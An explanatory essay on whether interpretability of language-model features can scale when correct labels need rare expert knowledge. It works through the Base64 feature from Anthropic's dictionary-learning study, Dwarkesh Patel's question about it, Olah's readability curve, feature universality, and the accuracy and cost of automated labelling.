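# Reading model features that require rare expert knowledge: can interpretability scale?

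## The Base64 feature and how features are read

In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, researchers try to explain how a neural network produces its output by analyzing its internal calculations. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, a common approach is to break the internal activity into thousands or millions of components, called features, and write a short description of each. Many features are easy for a non-specialist to describe, such as one that is active almost only on Arabic text.

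Some features do require expert knowledge to read. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a feature that made no sense to the researchers until a colleague recognised a detail of Base64, a scheme for writing computer data as letters and digits. The researchers worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and were studying a tiny model. In March 2024 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think*, asked whether this was a bad sign. If reading one feature of a toy model took esoteric knowledge, perhaps no human could read the features of a much more capable model.

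### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at every token it estimates how likely each possible next token is. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Bricken and colleagues chose about the simplest model that still contains the part they wanted to understand. It is a transformer, the standard design for language models, but it has only one layer, and they trained it on 100 billion tokens of text. The part they analyzed has 512 neurons, so it produces a list of 512 numbers for each token.

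Reading the neurons one at a time mostly fails, because a typical neuron is active on several unrelated kinds of text. One neuron in this model is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons. This can work because most things are absent from most text. A model that uses overlapping combinations for Korean and web requests rarely has to represent both at once.

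A feature is one of those combinations. More exactly, it is a direction in the model's activations (a fixed pattern across all 512 numbers) that is active on some kinds of input and affects the output. Bricken and colleagues write the activations *x* at a given token as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

Each *d* is the fixed direction of one feature. Each *f* is the strength of that feature at this token and is either zero or positive, and *b* is a constant. With more features than neurons, the sum has infinitely many solutions. Requiring nearly all the strengths to be zero at any one token narrows them down.

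A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find such a sum. One half of it takes the 512 numbers and computes a strength for every feature, as a weighted sum with negative results set to zero. The other half multiplies each strength by its direction, adds everything up and so rebuilds the original list. Training adjusts both halves to keep this quantity small:

average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

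Here *x̂* is the rebuilt list, so the left-hand term grows when the copy is poor. The right-hand term grows when many features are active together, and the researcher sets λ to decide how heavily to penalize this. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion lists of activations. Nobody tells the autoencoder what to look for, so it can find features that nobody expected, and none of the features it finds has a name.

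A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is the list of features it has learned, and the researcher chooses its size. For the same 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They give each feature a code made of the model, the dictionary and a serial number, so A/1/2357 is feature 2,357 in dictionary A/1, which has 4,096 features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2026) move beyond toy models and report on features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger commercial model.

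### How a person labels a feature

A label is a short natural-language statement of what a feature responds to or does. Whoever writes it usually starts from a collection of passages on which the feature is active. In earlier work, Bricken and colleagues tended to focus on the passages with the strongest activations. They came to see this as a weakness, because many neurons look coherent at high activations but respond to a mix of unrelated things at lower ones. So they divided the range between zero and the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from each.

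The researcher also looks at which tokens the feature makes more likely. Multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output weights gives each token in the vocabulary a logit weight, which shows roughly how strongly the feature promotes or suppresses that token as the next one. The autoencoder is trained without access to the model's output, so if a feature is active on Arabic and also raises the odds of Arabic characters, this is evidence that the model uses the feature and that the autoencoder has not merely picked up a pattern in the text.

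After looking at the passages and tokens, the researcher guesses a label and tests it. For feature A/1/3450 the guess was Arabic script, which was easy to test automatically because Arabic letters occupy known ranges of character codes. One test measures what Bricken and colleagues call specificity, which is whether the text is in Arabic script when the feature is active. Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active, and that share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active. The other test measures sensitivity, which is whether the feature is active when Arabic script is present. The results for sensitivity were less consistent. For example, the feature is not active on the common prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature is active instead.

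The researcher can also intervene on the feature. Bricken and colleagues subtracted the Arabic feature from the activations, ran the rest of the model as usual, and found that its predictions of Arabic text got worse. They also held the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of the numbers from 1 to 10, and they report that in tests of this kind the new text fit the feature's label.

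The quality of such a test depends on how much the tester knows. For a feature that is active on DNA sequences, the automatic test counted only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G as DNA. Bricken and colleagues checked a sample of cases where the test and the feature disagreed, and the text was DNA in all but two. For instance, the feature was active on the characters 5'-, which biologists write before a sequence but the test did not include.

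All this takes time. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues trusted no measure of interpretability more than human judgement, so one of them, Adam Jermyn, scored a random set of features and neurons blind. For each he formed an interpretation and then awarded:

- up to 3 points for his confidence in it
- up to 5 for how well the active tokens fitted it
- up to 3 for how well the likelier next tokens fitted it
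- up to 3 for how specific it was

The maximum score was 14. A consolation point was available when some of the likelier tokens did not fit but had clearly weaker effects than those that did. He scored each feature's intervals separately. The median feature interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form any hypothesis about it.

That wide gap supports the claim that features are much easier to read than neurons, but it comes from one judge, who was an author of the paper, and a small sample of 412 intervals across 162 features and neurons. Even if all 162 had come from dictionary A/1, which has 4,096 entries, Jermyn would have covered about 4% of one dictionary for one layer of a toy model. The same number would be about 0.1% of the largest dictionary. For larger samples, the team had Claude write and score the labels.

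A rare-knowledge feature is one whose correct label requires knowledge that few or no people have. Such a feature can still score high on Jermyn's scale, because an annotator can be confident and fairly specific about a label that is true but misses what sets the feature apart. This could easily have happened with one of the Base64 features.

### How Base64 works

Computers store data in bytes. A byte is eight binary digits, or bits, and can take 256 different values. Some channels, often for historical reasons, can carry only plain text, and Base64 gets arbitrary bytes through them by rewriting the bytes with 64 ordinary characters. Josefsson (2006), in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, sets out the procedure as an internet standard:

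1. Take three bytes and write out their bits in a row, 24 in all.
2. Cut the row into four groups of six bits.
3. Read each group as a number, which will lie between 0 and 63.
4. Replace each number with a character: A to Z for 0 to 25, a to z for 26 to 51, the digits for 52 to 61, then + and /.

If the data run out partway through a set of three bytes, zero bits fill the last group and equals signs pad the end.

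Three spaces make a good example. In ASCII, the old standard code for English letters, digits and punctuation, the space is number 32, or 00100000 in bits. Three of them in a row come out like this:

```
three bytes    00100000  00100000  00100000
regrouped      001000  000010  000000  100000
as numbers     8       2       0       32
in Base64      I       C       A       g
```

In Base64, three spaces become "ICAg" and six become "ICAgICAg". Programmers indent their code with runs of spaces, so a file of code in Base64 tends to contain this string many times. Someone who has read enough of these files may recognize it, but to other people it has no obvious meaning.

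Decoding Base64 reverses the encoding procedure. It takes no key or skill, and Python, like most programming languages, comes with a function that does it.

### From one Base64 feature to three

In the dictionary of 512 features, a single feature, A/0/45, seems to be active on every token of every Base64 string, and it makes further Base64 tokens more likely. The dictionary of 4,096 has three Base64 features that together cover the same tokens, and the dictionary of 16,384 has many more. Bricken and colleagues call this replacement of a broad feature by narrower ones "feature splitting."

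A/1/2357 is active mainly on letters within Base64, and A/1/2364 mainly on single digits. It is not obvious why a model would have separate features for these. Both promote nearly the same next tokens, except that the digits feature gives far less weight to digits. In a thread about the work, thebasepoint (2023), one of the paper's authors, attributes this difference to the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens before the model receives it. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits, so the model receives "78" as one token, never as "7" followed by "8". A lone "7" therefore guarantees that the next token is not a digit, even when the string is random. Explaining the difference thus requires slightly unusual knowledge, although people who work on language models tend to have it.

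At first, A/1/1544 seemed to be active on a more or less random selection of Base64 strings. An annotator could have labelled it "Base64", and the label would have passed the specificity test, since the feature was active on Base64. But the label would not have explained the sensitivity failure, which was that the feature was inactive on many other Base64 strings. The team's automatic test for Base64 did not help either, because it modelled Base64 as a random sequence of its 64 characters. Such a model gives every string of a given length the same probability, whether the string encodes a photograph or a computer program.

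According to thebasepoint, Brian Chen, another co-author, noticed that the feature was especially strong on "ICAg" and that this is how Base64 encodes three spaces. Bricken and colleagues give a longer version of this clue, the token "ICAgICAg". Chen then ran the passages on which the feature was active through an ordinary Base64 decoder. Every passage decoded to readable text, usually snippets of code, according to thebasepoint. The team settled on the label "Base64 that encodes ASCII text".

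The paper describes the test a little more cautiously than the thread does. Bricken and colleagues report that the strongest examples for A/1/1544 contain stretches that decode to ASCII. The caution concerns alignment, because Base64 decodes in groups of four characters and a snippet from the middle of a string may begin partway through a group. The team therefore picked the stretch of each snippet that gave the most printable characters, which biases the test towards success. The letters feature and the digits feature provide a check on this bias, and the paper reports that none of their strongest examples contain stretches that decode to ASCII.

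The one-layer model probably has this feature because Base64-encoded ASCII text has regularities that help it predict the next token better than if it treated all Base64 alike. It can use these regularities without decoding Base64. They arise because every ASCII byte begins with a zero bit. For instance, the first character in each group of four can only be a capital letter or one of the letters a to f. Bricken and colleagues seem to have been surprised that a model would distinguish kinds of Base64, and they point out that a researcher who searches only for features she expects would never have looked for this one.

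Chen needed rare knowledge to recognise the string, but not to run the decoder. In the 2024 interview Bricken credited "someone on the team who clearly knows way too much about Base64", and the paper has 25 authors, so this kind of expertise was evidently rare even among specialists. Anyone with a laptop who thought of trying the decoder could have run it and judged the result, because program code looks nothing like gibberish.

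The case is also mild because Base64 is a human invention with a public specification, and a tool for testing Chen's hunch already existed. A feature that tracks a regularity no one has ever described would have no specification and no existing tool to test it.

Before Chen's discovery, A/1/1544 looked like a fault. According to thebasepoint, the team ran into countless features that they took for possible bugs, and nearly all of them made sense on careful inspection. But real faults do exist. Of the 4,096 features in A/1, Bricken and colleagues set aside 292 that were active on less than one token in a million, since such features almost never have a readable meaning and seem to be by-products of the training method. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic who replicated the main results, found a similar cluster in his own dictionary. It contained more than half of his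 features, and almost all of those shared a single direction. The same direction appeared when he retrained from a different random start, which made him think that it was a real property of the model, but he could not say what it meant. Someone who cannot interpret a feature has no sure way to tell whether the autoencoder went wrong or whether the right expert has not yet seen it.

### Patel's question

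Patel raised the matter in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken* (2024), dated 28 March 2024 and subtitled "How to Build & Understand GPT-7's Mind". His guests were Trenton Bricken, first-named author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, who worked on interpretability at Anthropic, and Sholto Douglas, who worked on Google's Gemini models. By the time Patel recorded a second conversation with them in 2025, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Douglas had also joined Anthropic.

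About ten minutes before Base64 came up, Patel had asked Bricken how anyone could know that a label such as "deception" was correct, particularly for a model whose output people could not understand. The conversation then turned to whether different models learn the same features, and Patel wondered if that was a reason to worry less about AI systems being alien to us. Bricken told the Base64 story partly to counter that idea. He called the model's behaviour "Shoggoth-esque", after the shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, whose name AI researchers use for the inhuman side of language models. Speaking from memory, he mistakenly said that the digits feature predicts more digits, when in the paper it predicts fewer.

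Patel drew a different lesson from the story, suggesting that smarter models might be harder to interpret because reading them would need somebody with "esoteric knowledge", like the colleague who happened to know about Base64. He then brought up "the million line pull request". A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program's code, which other programmers normally review before accepting them. With one that large, he asked, doesn't it follow that "there is no human that's going to be able to decode two different features"?

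This jumps from knowledge that one person in a team has to knowledge that nobody has, and also from a string of a few dozen characters to a million lines of code. Neither guest separated the two jumps. Douglas joked that this is when a reviewer asks for smaller changes. Bricken agreed that one could do that, and added that a feature becoming active for the first time is itself a warning sign. He also said that researchers could merge the narrow features back into a single Base64 feature, and that models already write better labels than people in some cases. For one feature that a human had labeled "Latin words", the model's label was Latin words that define plants.

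## The view that more capable models will be harder to read

Patel's worry combines several obstacles that call for different remedies. It helps to grade features by who could write the correct label:

- Known to few people: one person with the right background could write the label alone. The Base64 feature A/1/1544 belongs here.
- Known only in combination: the label draws on several specialisms that no one person has mastered. An invented example is a feature active on COBOL programs that misapply one rule of Danish tax law, which would probably take a programmer and a tax lawyer working together.
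- Known to nobody: the feature tracks a regularity that no one has described, so there is no expert to find.

There are three separate arguments that features requiring rare expert knowledge to read will become more common as models improve. The first is about how people divide up knowledge, the second about how rarely most concepts occur in text, and the third about whether a model needs human concepts.

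### No single reviewer has enough expertise

A language model learns from text by people in every profession, which covers far more fields than any one reviewer has studied or worked in. This gap already shows in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues trained on the Pile, a large collection of text with a strong bias towards scientific writing. In the dictionary of 512 features, three respond to technical writing. In the dictionary of 16,384 features, these have split by academic subject. One feature covers abstract algebra and topology and promotes words like "quotient" and "subgroup", while another covers gravitation and field theory and promotes "gauge" and "Lagrangian". An annotator with no mathematics could label both "technical writing", which is correct but leaves out the subjects that distinguish them.

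Claude 3 Sonnet has features for a much wider range of subjects. Templeton and colleagues examined the features closest in direction to one about immunology and found clusters for particular diseases, microscopic parts of the immune system and laboratory techniques, with a separate cluster for legal immunity. Other features respond to type signatures in code or to single neighbourhoods. Their largest dictionary has about 12 million features that are ever active. At one minute per label, which is optimistic for a feature like A/1/1544, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need a century to label them all.

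More staff would reduce the time needed from a century, but someone would still have to decide which specialist should see which feature. This was fairly easy for A/1/1544, because the passages were visibly Base64. It would be harder for the COBOL feature. The programmer would see ordinary working code and the lawyer would see a program he cannot read, so each might dismiss the feature as noise.

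Templeton and colleagues suspect that their feature labels miss distinctions. They had trouble measuring whether a feature is active whenever the text fits its label, partly because many features may represent "something more specific than we are able to glean" from the example passages. They expect this problem to get worse as features become more abstract.

The argument depends on the share of features that specialists can label and generalists cannot, but neither Bricken and colleagues nor Templeton and colleagues report it. In the first study, Jermyn did the blind scoring alone. In the second, Claude 3 Opus wrote and tested labels for 100 random features from Claude 3 Sonnet. Neither study compared annotators with different knowledge. A proper test would give the same random features to generalists and to the relevant specialists, score both sets of labels on new text, and then repeat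 this on larger models. Without such a test, the claim that the share grows with model size is a plausible guess.

### Rare concepts need very large dictionaries

A feature can be read only if a dictionary contains it, and Templeton and colleagues found that whether it does depends heavily on how often the concept occurs in text. They trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and searched them for features about particular things. To look for a Richard Feynman feature, for instance, they gave the model the phrase "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five features most active on the last token, and had Claude label them. A human rater then judged whether any label was specifically about Feynman. A label about mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman did not count, but one that said "especially" Feynman was just specific enough to count.

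They then set the presence of features against word counts for four kinds of concept (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), with 100 to 200 examples of each. The frequency at which a dictionary becomes more likely than not to contain a concept turned out to be slightly below this value:

1 / (number of features in use)

A feature counts as in use if it was active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens, and as dead if it was not. Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, so these dictionaries cover less than their nominal size suggests. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported sizes and shares of dead features.

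| Features in the dictionary | Share never active | Features in use | Even chance of a feature if the concept occurs about once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1.0 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 12 million tokens |

The thresholds were similar for all four kinds of concept, and the curves for the three dictionaries nearly overlapped after the team rescaled the results by the number of features in use. As a rough forecast, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens should need a dictionary with about a billion features in use. If an autoencoder has to see each concept a fixed number of times, the training data must grow in proportion.

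The largest dictionary was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. They think they are quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. They estimate that finding the rest in every layer with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model did.

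Patel imagined a person failing to understand a feature, whereas here much of the specialised material never gets a feature of its own. The model can still use a concept that lacks its own feature. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together specify New York City. But a reviewer reading a list of feature labels would not find the city on it.

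Larger dictionaries would fill some of these gaps by adding features for increasingly rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues speculate about a link to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is about 1/n as common as the first. If the law holds here, the millionth feature stands for something ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth. The rarer concepts are presumably also more specialised.

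That supposition is only partly right, because how often a concept appears in the training data is different from how many people understand it. Base64 already has a feature in the small dictionary of 512, which suggests that it is common in the training text, although few people could say how it works. In the same one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found a feature for "pone", an abbreviation of the journal name PLOS ONE that appears in citations. They calculate that at least one token in 10,000 in the Pile is an abbreviation for a journal from this publisher, yet most people outside the sciences would not know what "pone" means. Millions of people know the London boroughs, but the team could find no feature for about 40% of them, even in a very large dictionary.

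The frequency results give little direct evidence about expertise, because every concept in the test has a one-word name and anyone can look up an obscure element. The word counts were rough too, since a search for the element "lead" also counts the verb. The autoencoders' training text resembled the model's, so the team could not tell in which of the two a concept's frequency matters.

### Concepts that no human has

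Someone reading a model's features can look up an obscure element in a reference book or ask a lawyer about Danish tax law. The remaining argument is that very capable models will use concepts that no book or expert covers. Its best-known form is a curve by Chris Olah, who later co-authored both of the Anthropic papers on dictionaries. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher writing as evhub (2019), described the curve in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long discussions with Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI.

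The curve plots how readable a model is against how capable it is. It starts with very simple models such as linear regression, which assigns one number to each input and is easy to read. Somewhat stronger models are confusing. Olah's theory is that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. As capability increases further, the curve rises because the concepts become crisp and human-like. His evidence was that InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an earlier and weaker one. Around human-level performance, the curve falls again as models start using concepts that are just as crisp but alien to people. Hubinger doubted this final decline and thought it might disappear if the overseer had AI assistance.

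Hubinger warned that the post was his interpretation and not necessarily what Olah believed. Olah replied that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views". Another commenter asked him where AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, would sit on the curve. Olah said he could only speculate, but that it probably had abstractions that human players lack. He added that even ordinary vision models have abstractions that people lack until they study the models, and that he had learned a lot about telling dog species apart this way. He hoped that people could understand AlphaGo Zero's abstractions with effort, and he expected the downward slope to consist of abstractions that "take more and more effort to understand".

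Olah's claim is milder than the word "alien" suggests. He thinks a feature that nobody understands today can become one that a few people understand, once somebody has done the work of studying it. The dog features went from not understood to understood only for Olah himself, since breeders presumably knew the differences already.

The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, hosted by the University of Chicago, gives three reasons to expect more capable models to be harder to read. There may be many workable ways to divide up the world, with the human way reflecting human needs and brains. Unfamiliar concepts may be more useful for hard tasks, such as predicting the results of physics experiments. Or the world may be very different from the human picture of it, so a more accurate model would move away from that picture.

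The essay predicts this for some concepts but not others. Once a system can reliably identify dogs by the features people use, there may be no better method, in which case a stronger system would not need a different one. In physics, however, people have repeatedly replaced their own concepts since ancient Greece, and a capable AI system would probably continue to replace them. The essay also predicts new concepts that are specific to one purpose, much as "pawn" makes sense only to someone who already understands chess. None of this is experimental evidence, but it makes the prediction more specific. A reviewer might find a very capable model quite readable on everyday subjects but incomprehensible on mathematics.

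Olah's observations cover only small and medium-sized vision models, which belong to the dip and the recovery from it, and not the part of the curve that matters most here. Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post about a year later, found even that evidence weak. He noted that researchers had little idea how the vision models built their supposedly human-like concepts, and that images generated to activate one neuron as strongly as possible could look like nothing recognizable. He also pointed out that a concept may be easy to understand but hard to recover, as when neuroscientists struggle to read human concepts from the wiring and chemistry of a brain. Sparse autoencoders have since made recovery easier for language models, but the missing boroughs show that the problem is not solved.

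It is doubtful that language models follow the curve at all. The post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* reports an exchange with Neel Nanda, who thought the diagram was wrong for them. He said that very small image models are hard to interpret, but that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones. The post's original assumption was that a one-layer transformer belongs with linear regression at the simple end and that the large models of the day were still in the dip. The post also notes that it is unclear where a model like GPT-3 belongs on the horizontal axis, since it was already superhuman in some respects.

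Olah replied that people should not take the graph "too seriously". He had made it for a talk in about 2017 to illustrate a vague intuition. He still thought that some models become harder to understand and then easier, but he listed several possible causes besides confused concepts. The weaker models might have fitted their training data too closely, or the pattern might be specific to vision. For language models, he suspected that the main cause is superposition, the packing of many features into few neurons. If he is right, better dictionaries should make the dip shallower, because they are designed to undo superposition, but they would not prevent a decline caused by unfamiliar concepts.

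Another commenter suggested plotting the amount of a model's ability that people understand, rather than the share. People can understand nearly everything a tiny transformer does, but it does very little. By this measure, a larger model could be less transparent overall and still contain more that people can read. This fits Patel's question fairly well, since a reviewer of a million-line change would care a lot about the part she could not read.

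### Reusing labels across models

The few experts who can recognize a rare feature might have to label it again in every new model. Bricken and colleagues found some reason to think that a label can be reused, because similar features appear in separately trained models, a property they call universality.

They trained a second one-layer model with the same design and data but a different random start, and then trained a dictionary on it. For each feature in A/1, they found the feature in the new dictionary whose activations correlated most strongly with it, where 1 is a perfect match. The median correlation was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. The Arabic, Hebrew and DNA features all scored above 0.9, the "pone" feature 0.98, and the main Base64 feature 0.85. The team had also seen a Base64 neuron in earlier models of a different design. The Base64 feature appeared so reliably that they treated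 its absence as a sign that something had gone wrong in training.

So once Chen or someone like him has labelled a feature, a correlation test might find the same feature in the next model without an expert. But Bricken and colleagues call their comparison the most minimal version of universality one could hope for. The two models had the same design and data, and neither was more capable. The 0.85 correlation is also for A/1/2357, which responds mainly to letters in Base64, rather than A/1/1544, the feature that took rare knowledge to label.

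Features can also fail to recur even when the model stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on one model with identical data, changing only the random start. They matched features across each pair of dictionaries and counted a match as shared if the two directions were close enough. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. The figure was 42% for a smaller dictionary on a smaller model, and overlap generally fell as dictionaries grew. Older types of autoencoder, including the type Bricken and colleagues used, gave more consistent results.

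Some of the unshared features would interest a specialist. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted the feature's activity well. The closest feature in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign-language text. A lawyer's label for the first feature would have been useless for the second dictionary.

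However, the features that fail to recur may not matter much. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, and most features reappeared in nearly all of them (stable) or almost none (unstable). The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them only modestly affected the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. As a group, the unstable features also covered much the same region of the model's activations in each dictionary, which suggests that the dictionaries were dividing up the same material in different ways.

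For a small model, then, the features that appear in one dictionary but not another mostly concern spelling, not expert knowledge. This result is hard to extend to the cases that worry Patel. If the relation that Templeton and colleagues found holds for GPT-2, a dictionary of 16,384 features contains few concepts that occur less than about once in 16,000 tokens, so the experiment largely leaves out the long tail of rare concepts. Paulo and Belrose's evidence on frequency is also mixed. Their most rarely active features tended not to recur, but many other features that failed to recur were active more often than those found in every dictionary.

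Reusing labels also requires someone to have written them. Nanda's unexplained direction reappeared when he retrained, but he had no label to carry over.

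## The view that models can label what people cannot

A language model could write the missing labels. In automated labelling, one model (the explainer) writes a feature's label from examples, and a second (the scorer) usually tests it. A large model's training data includes case law, chemistry papers, botanical Latin and manuals for obsolete software, so it may recognise a pattern that any single reviewer would miss. The same model could examine every feature, so nobody would have to decide which specialist should see which one.

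People who hold this view also expect the labels to improve as models do. When Patel asked about the unknowns in superhuman models, Bricken answered that "the real hope here is automated interpretability". He described a feature that a person had labelled "Latin words" and a model had labelled as Latin words that define plants. This is only an anecdote, and he did not identify the feature, give a score for either label or explain who had decided that the model was right. The example is plausible, though, and anyone with a Latin dictionary could check such a label in a few minutes.

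### How one model tests another's label

The usual procedure comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They worked at OpenAI and labelled single neurons, but the steps are the same for features:

1. Run the model on a large body of text and record how active the feature is at each token.
2. Show the explainer a sample of passages with these activations, and ask for a short label.
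3. Give the scorer the label and some new passages without the activations. It predicts how active the feature is at each token, for instance on a scale from 0 to 9.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predictions and the true activations, which is the label's score.

If *p* is the prediction at a token, *a* is the true activation, p̄ and ā are their averages, and Σ means adding up over all the tokens, then:

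score = Σ(p − p̄)(a − ā) / √( Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(a − ā)² )

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the true values, and a 0 means the label did not help.

Suppose the feature in Bricken's anecdote is active on the Latin words for oak and rose but not on those for war and law. Suppose also that the scorer predicts 6 wherever the label seems to fit and 0 everywhere else.

| Token | True activation | Prediction from "Latin words" | Prediction from "Latin words that define plants" |
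|---|---|---|---|
| quercus (oak) | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| rosa (rose) | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| bellum (war) | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| lex (law) | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| window | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| seven | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The label "Latin words" scores 24/√(48 × 56), or about 0.46, and the narrower label scores 48/√(48 × 56), or about 0.93.

The test separates the two labels only because it includes *bellum* and *lex*. Without them, both labels lead to identical predictions and score 0.90. The more expert label can therefore score higher only if whoever assembles the test finds near misses like these to include. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) accordingly treats tests with near misses as stronger evidence for a label than tests on ordinary unseen text.

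### Models compared with human labellers

Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of a version of GPT-2. According to OpenAI's summary, the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had a label that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. The team also found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 failed to explain. GPT-4's labels were worse than those written by paid contractors. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates.

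*Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes from Bau Lab, summarises two trends in the results. Labels improved slowly as the explainer grew, but scores fell sharply as the model under study grew. If both trends held in general, automated labelling would work less well with each larger generation of models.

However, the decline may have more to do with neurons than with large models. A neuron that is active on several unrelated things has no good short label, even if the explainer is very capable. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions, or combinations of neurons, that were easy to explain. In the layer they used for comparison, these directions had an average score of 0.718, while the average neuron scored 0.147.

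Bricken and colleagues applied the procedure to features later in 2023, with Claude 2 as both explainer and scorer. They gave Claude 49 examples for each feature, drawn from all levels of activation. Ten of these showed the feature's strongest tokens in other contexts, to help Claude distinguish a feature for "the" in machine-learning papers from a feature for "the" in any text. Claude then predicted the feature's activation on each token of 60 new nine-token passages, 540 predictions in all. Twenty of these passages also showed the strongest tokens in other contexts, so the test included near misses.

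Claude predicted activations significantly better for features than for neurons. In another test, it used only the label to decide which tokens a feature or neuron would make more likely. Half of the candidate tokens were correct, so guessing would score 50%. Claude averaged 74% for features and 58% for neurons. These comparisons show that features are easier to label than neurons, but not whether Claude labels them better than a person would.

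*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) provides a closer comparison. The team used Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, to label features from two smaller models. Llama's labels scored about as well as a human's. Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, did not score much higher, although the team thought better prompts might have helped Claude.

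Model labels went from worse than human labels to roughly equal in about a year and a half, though the two studies used different components and different scores. Bricken's anecdote suggests something stronger than equality on average features. Most features in a dictionary do not need rare knowledge. If 1% of features did, a model could label all of those correctly where a person failed, and the average score would hardly change.

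Languages offer a better test, since few reviewers can read many of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of about 0.75 for machine-written labels on two tests like those Paulo and colleagues introduced. More specific features generally had better labels. As the view predicts, narrower features do not seem harder for a model to label for this kind of knowledge, although languages are among the best-documented subjects.

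In all these studies, except possibly the one on languages, a larger model labelled the features of a smaller one. GPT-4 explained GPT-2, and Claude 2 explained a one-layer model. Patel's question concerns the most capable model of its day, which has no larger model to explain it. That model could perhaps label its own features, or an earlier model with similar training data could do so, because labelling a rare-knowledge feature depends on whether the explainer was trained on the relevant material.

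### What it costs

Bricken and colleagues considered replacing all of a layer's true activations with predictions made from feature labels, to test how much of the layer's function the labels capture. They estimated that, at 2023 prices, doing this for 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000.

Paulo and colleagues reduced the compute needed for scoring by giving the scorer easier questions. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and picks out those on which the feature should be active. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks are in the right places. For the Latin feature, the scorer would judge whether a passage contains a Latin plant name in detection, and whether the marks are on *quercus* or some other word in fuzzing. They argue that a feature is inactive nearly all the time, so most of what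 a label can predict is whether the feature is active at all.

Their estimates for scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each are as follows:

| Scoring method | With Llama 3.1 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Predicting all activations at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Predicting activations one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

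Writing the labels costs about $200 per million features, much less than scoring them. At these rates, labeling the 12 million features in use in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost about $2,400 and detection scoring would add about $71,000, while the work would take one person a century.

Fuzzing and detection scores agree with human judgement about as well as full prediction scores do, and they take less compute. People rated how well 81 labels fitted the passages, on a scale from 1 to 4. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for full prediction and 0.59 for detection.

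Some of the savings come from using short passages, which makes the features that matter here harder to label. The explainer is given 40 passages of only 32 tokens each, and Paulo and colleagues expect it to do badly on features that depend on longer stretches of text. Even an explainer with knowledge of both COBOL and Danish tax law could fail on the invented COBOL feature, because 32 tokens of a program are unlikely to reveal which tax rule the program misapplies.

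The choice of text matters too, because even a model with extensive knowledge of a feature's subject cannot label the feature without passages that activate it. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 30% of the features in a large dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 9B were active no more than 200 times, and 15% were never active. With text closer to Gemma's training data, these shares fell to 15% and 1%.

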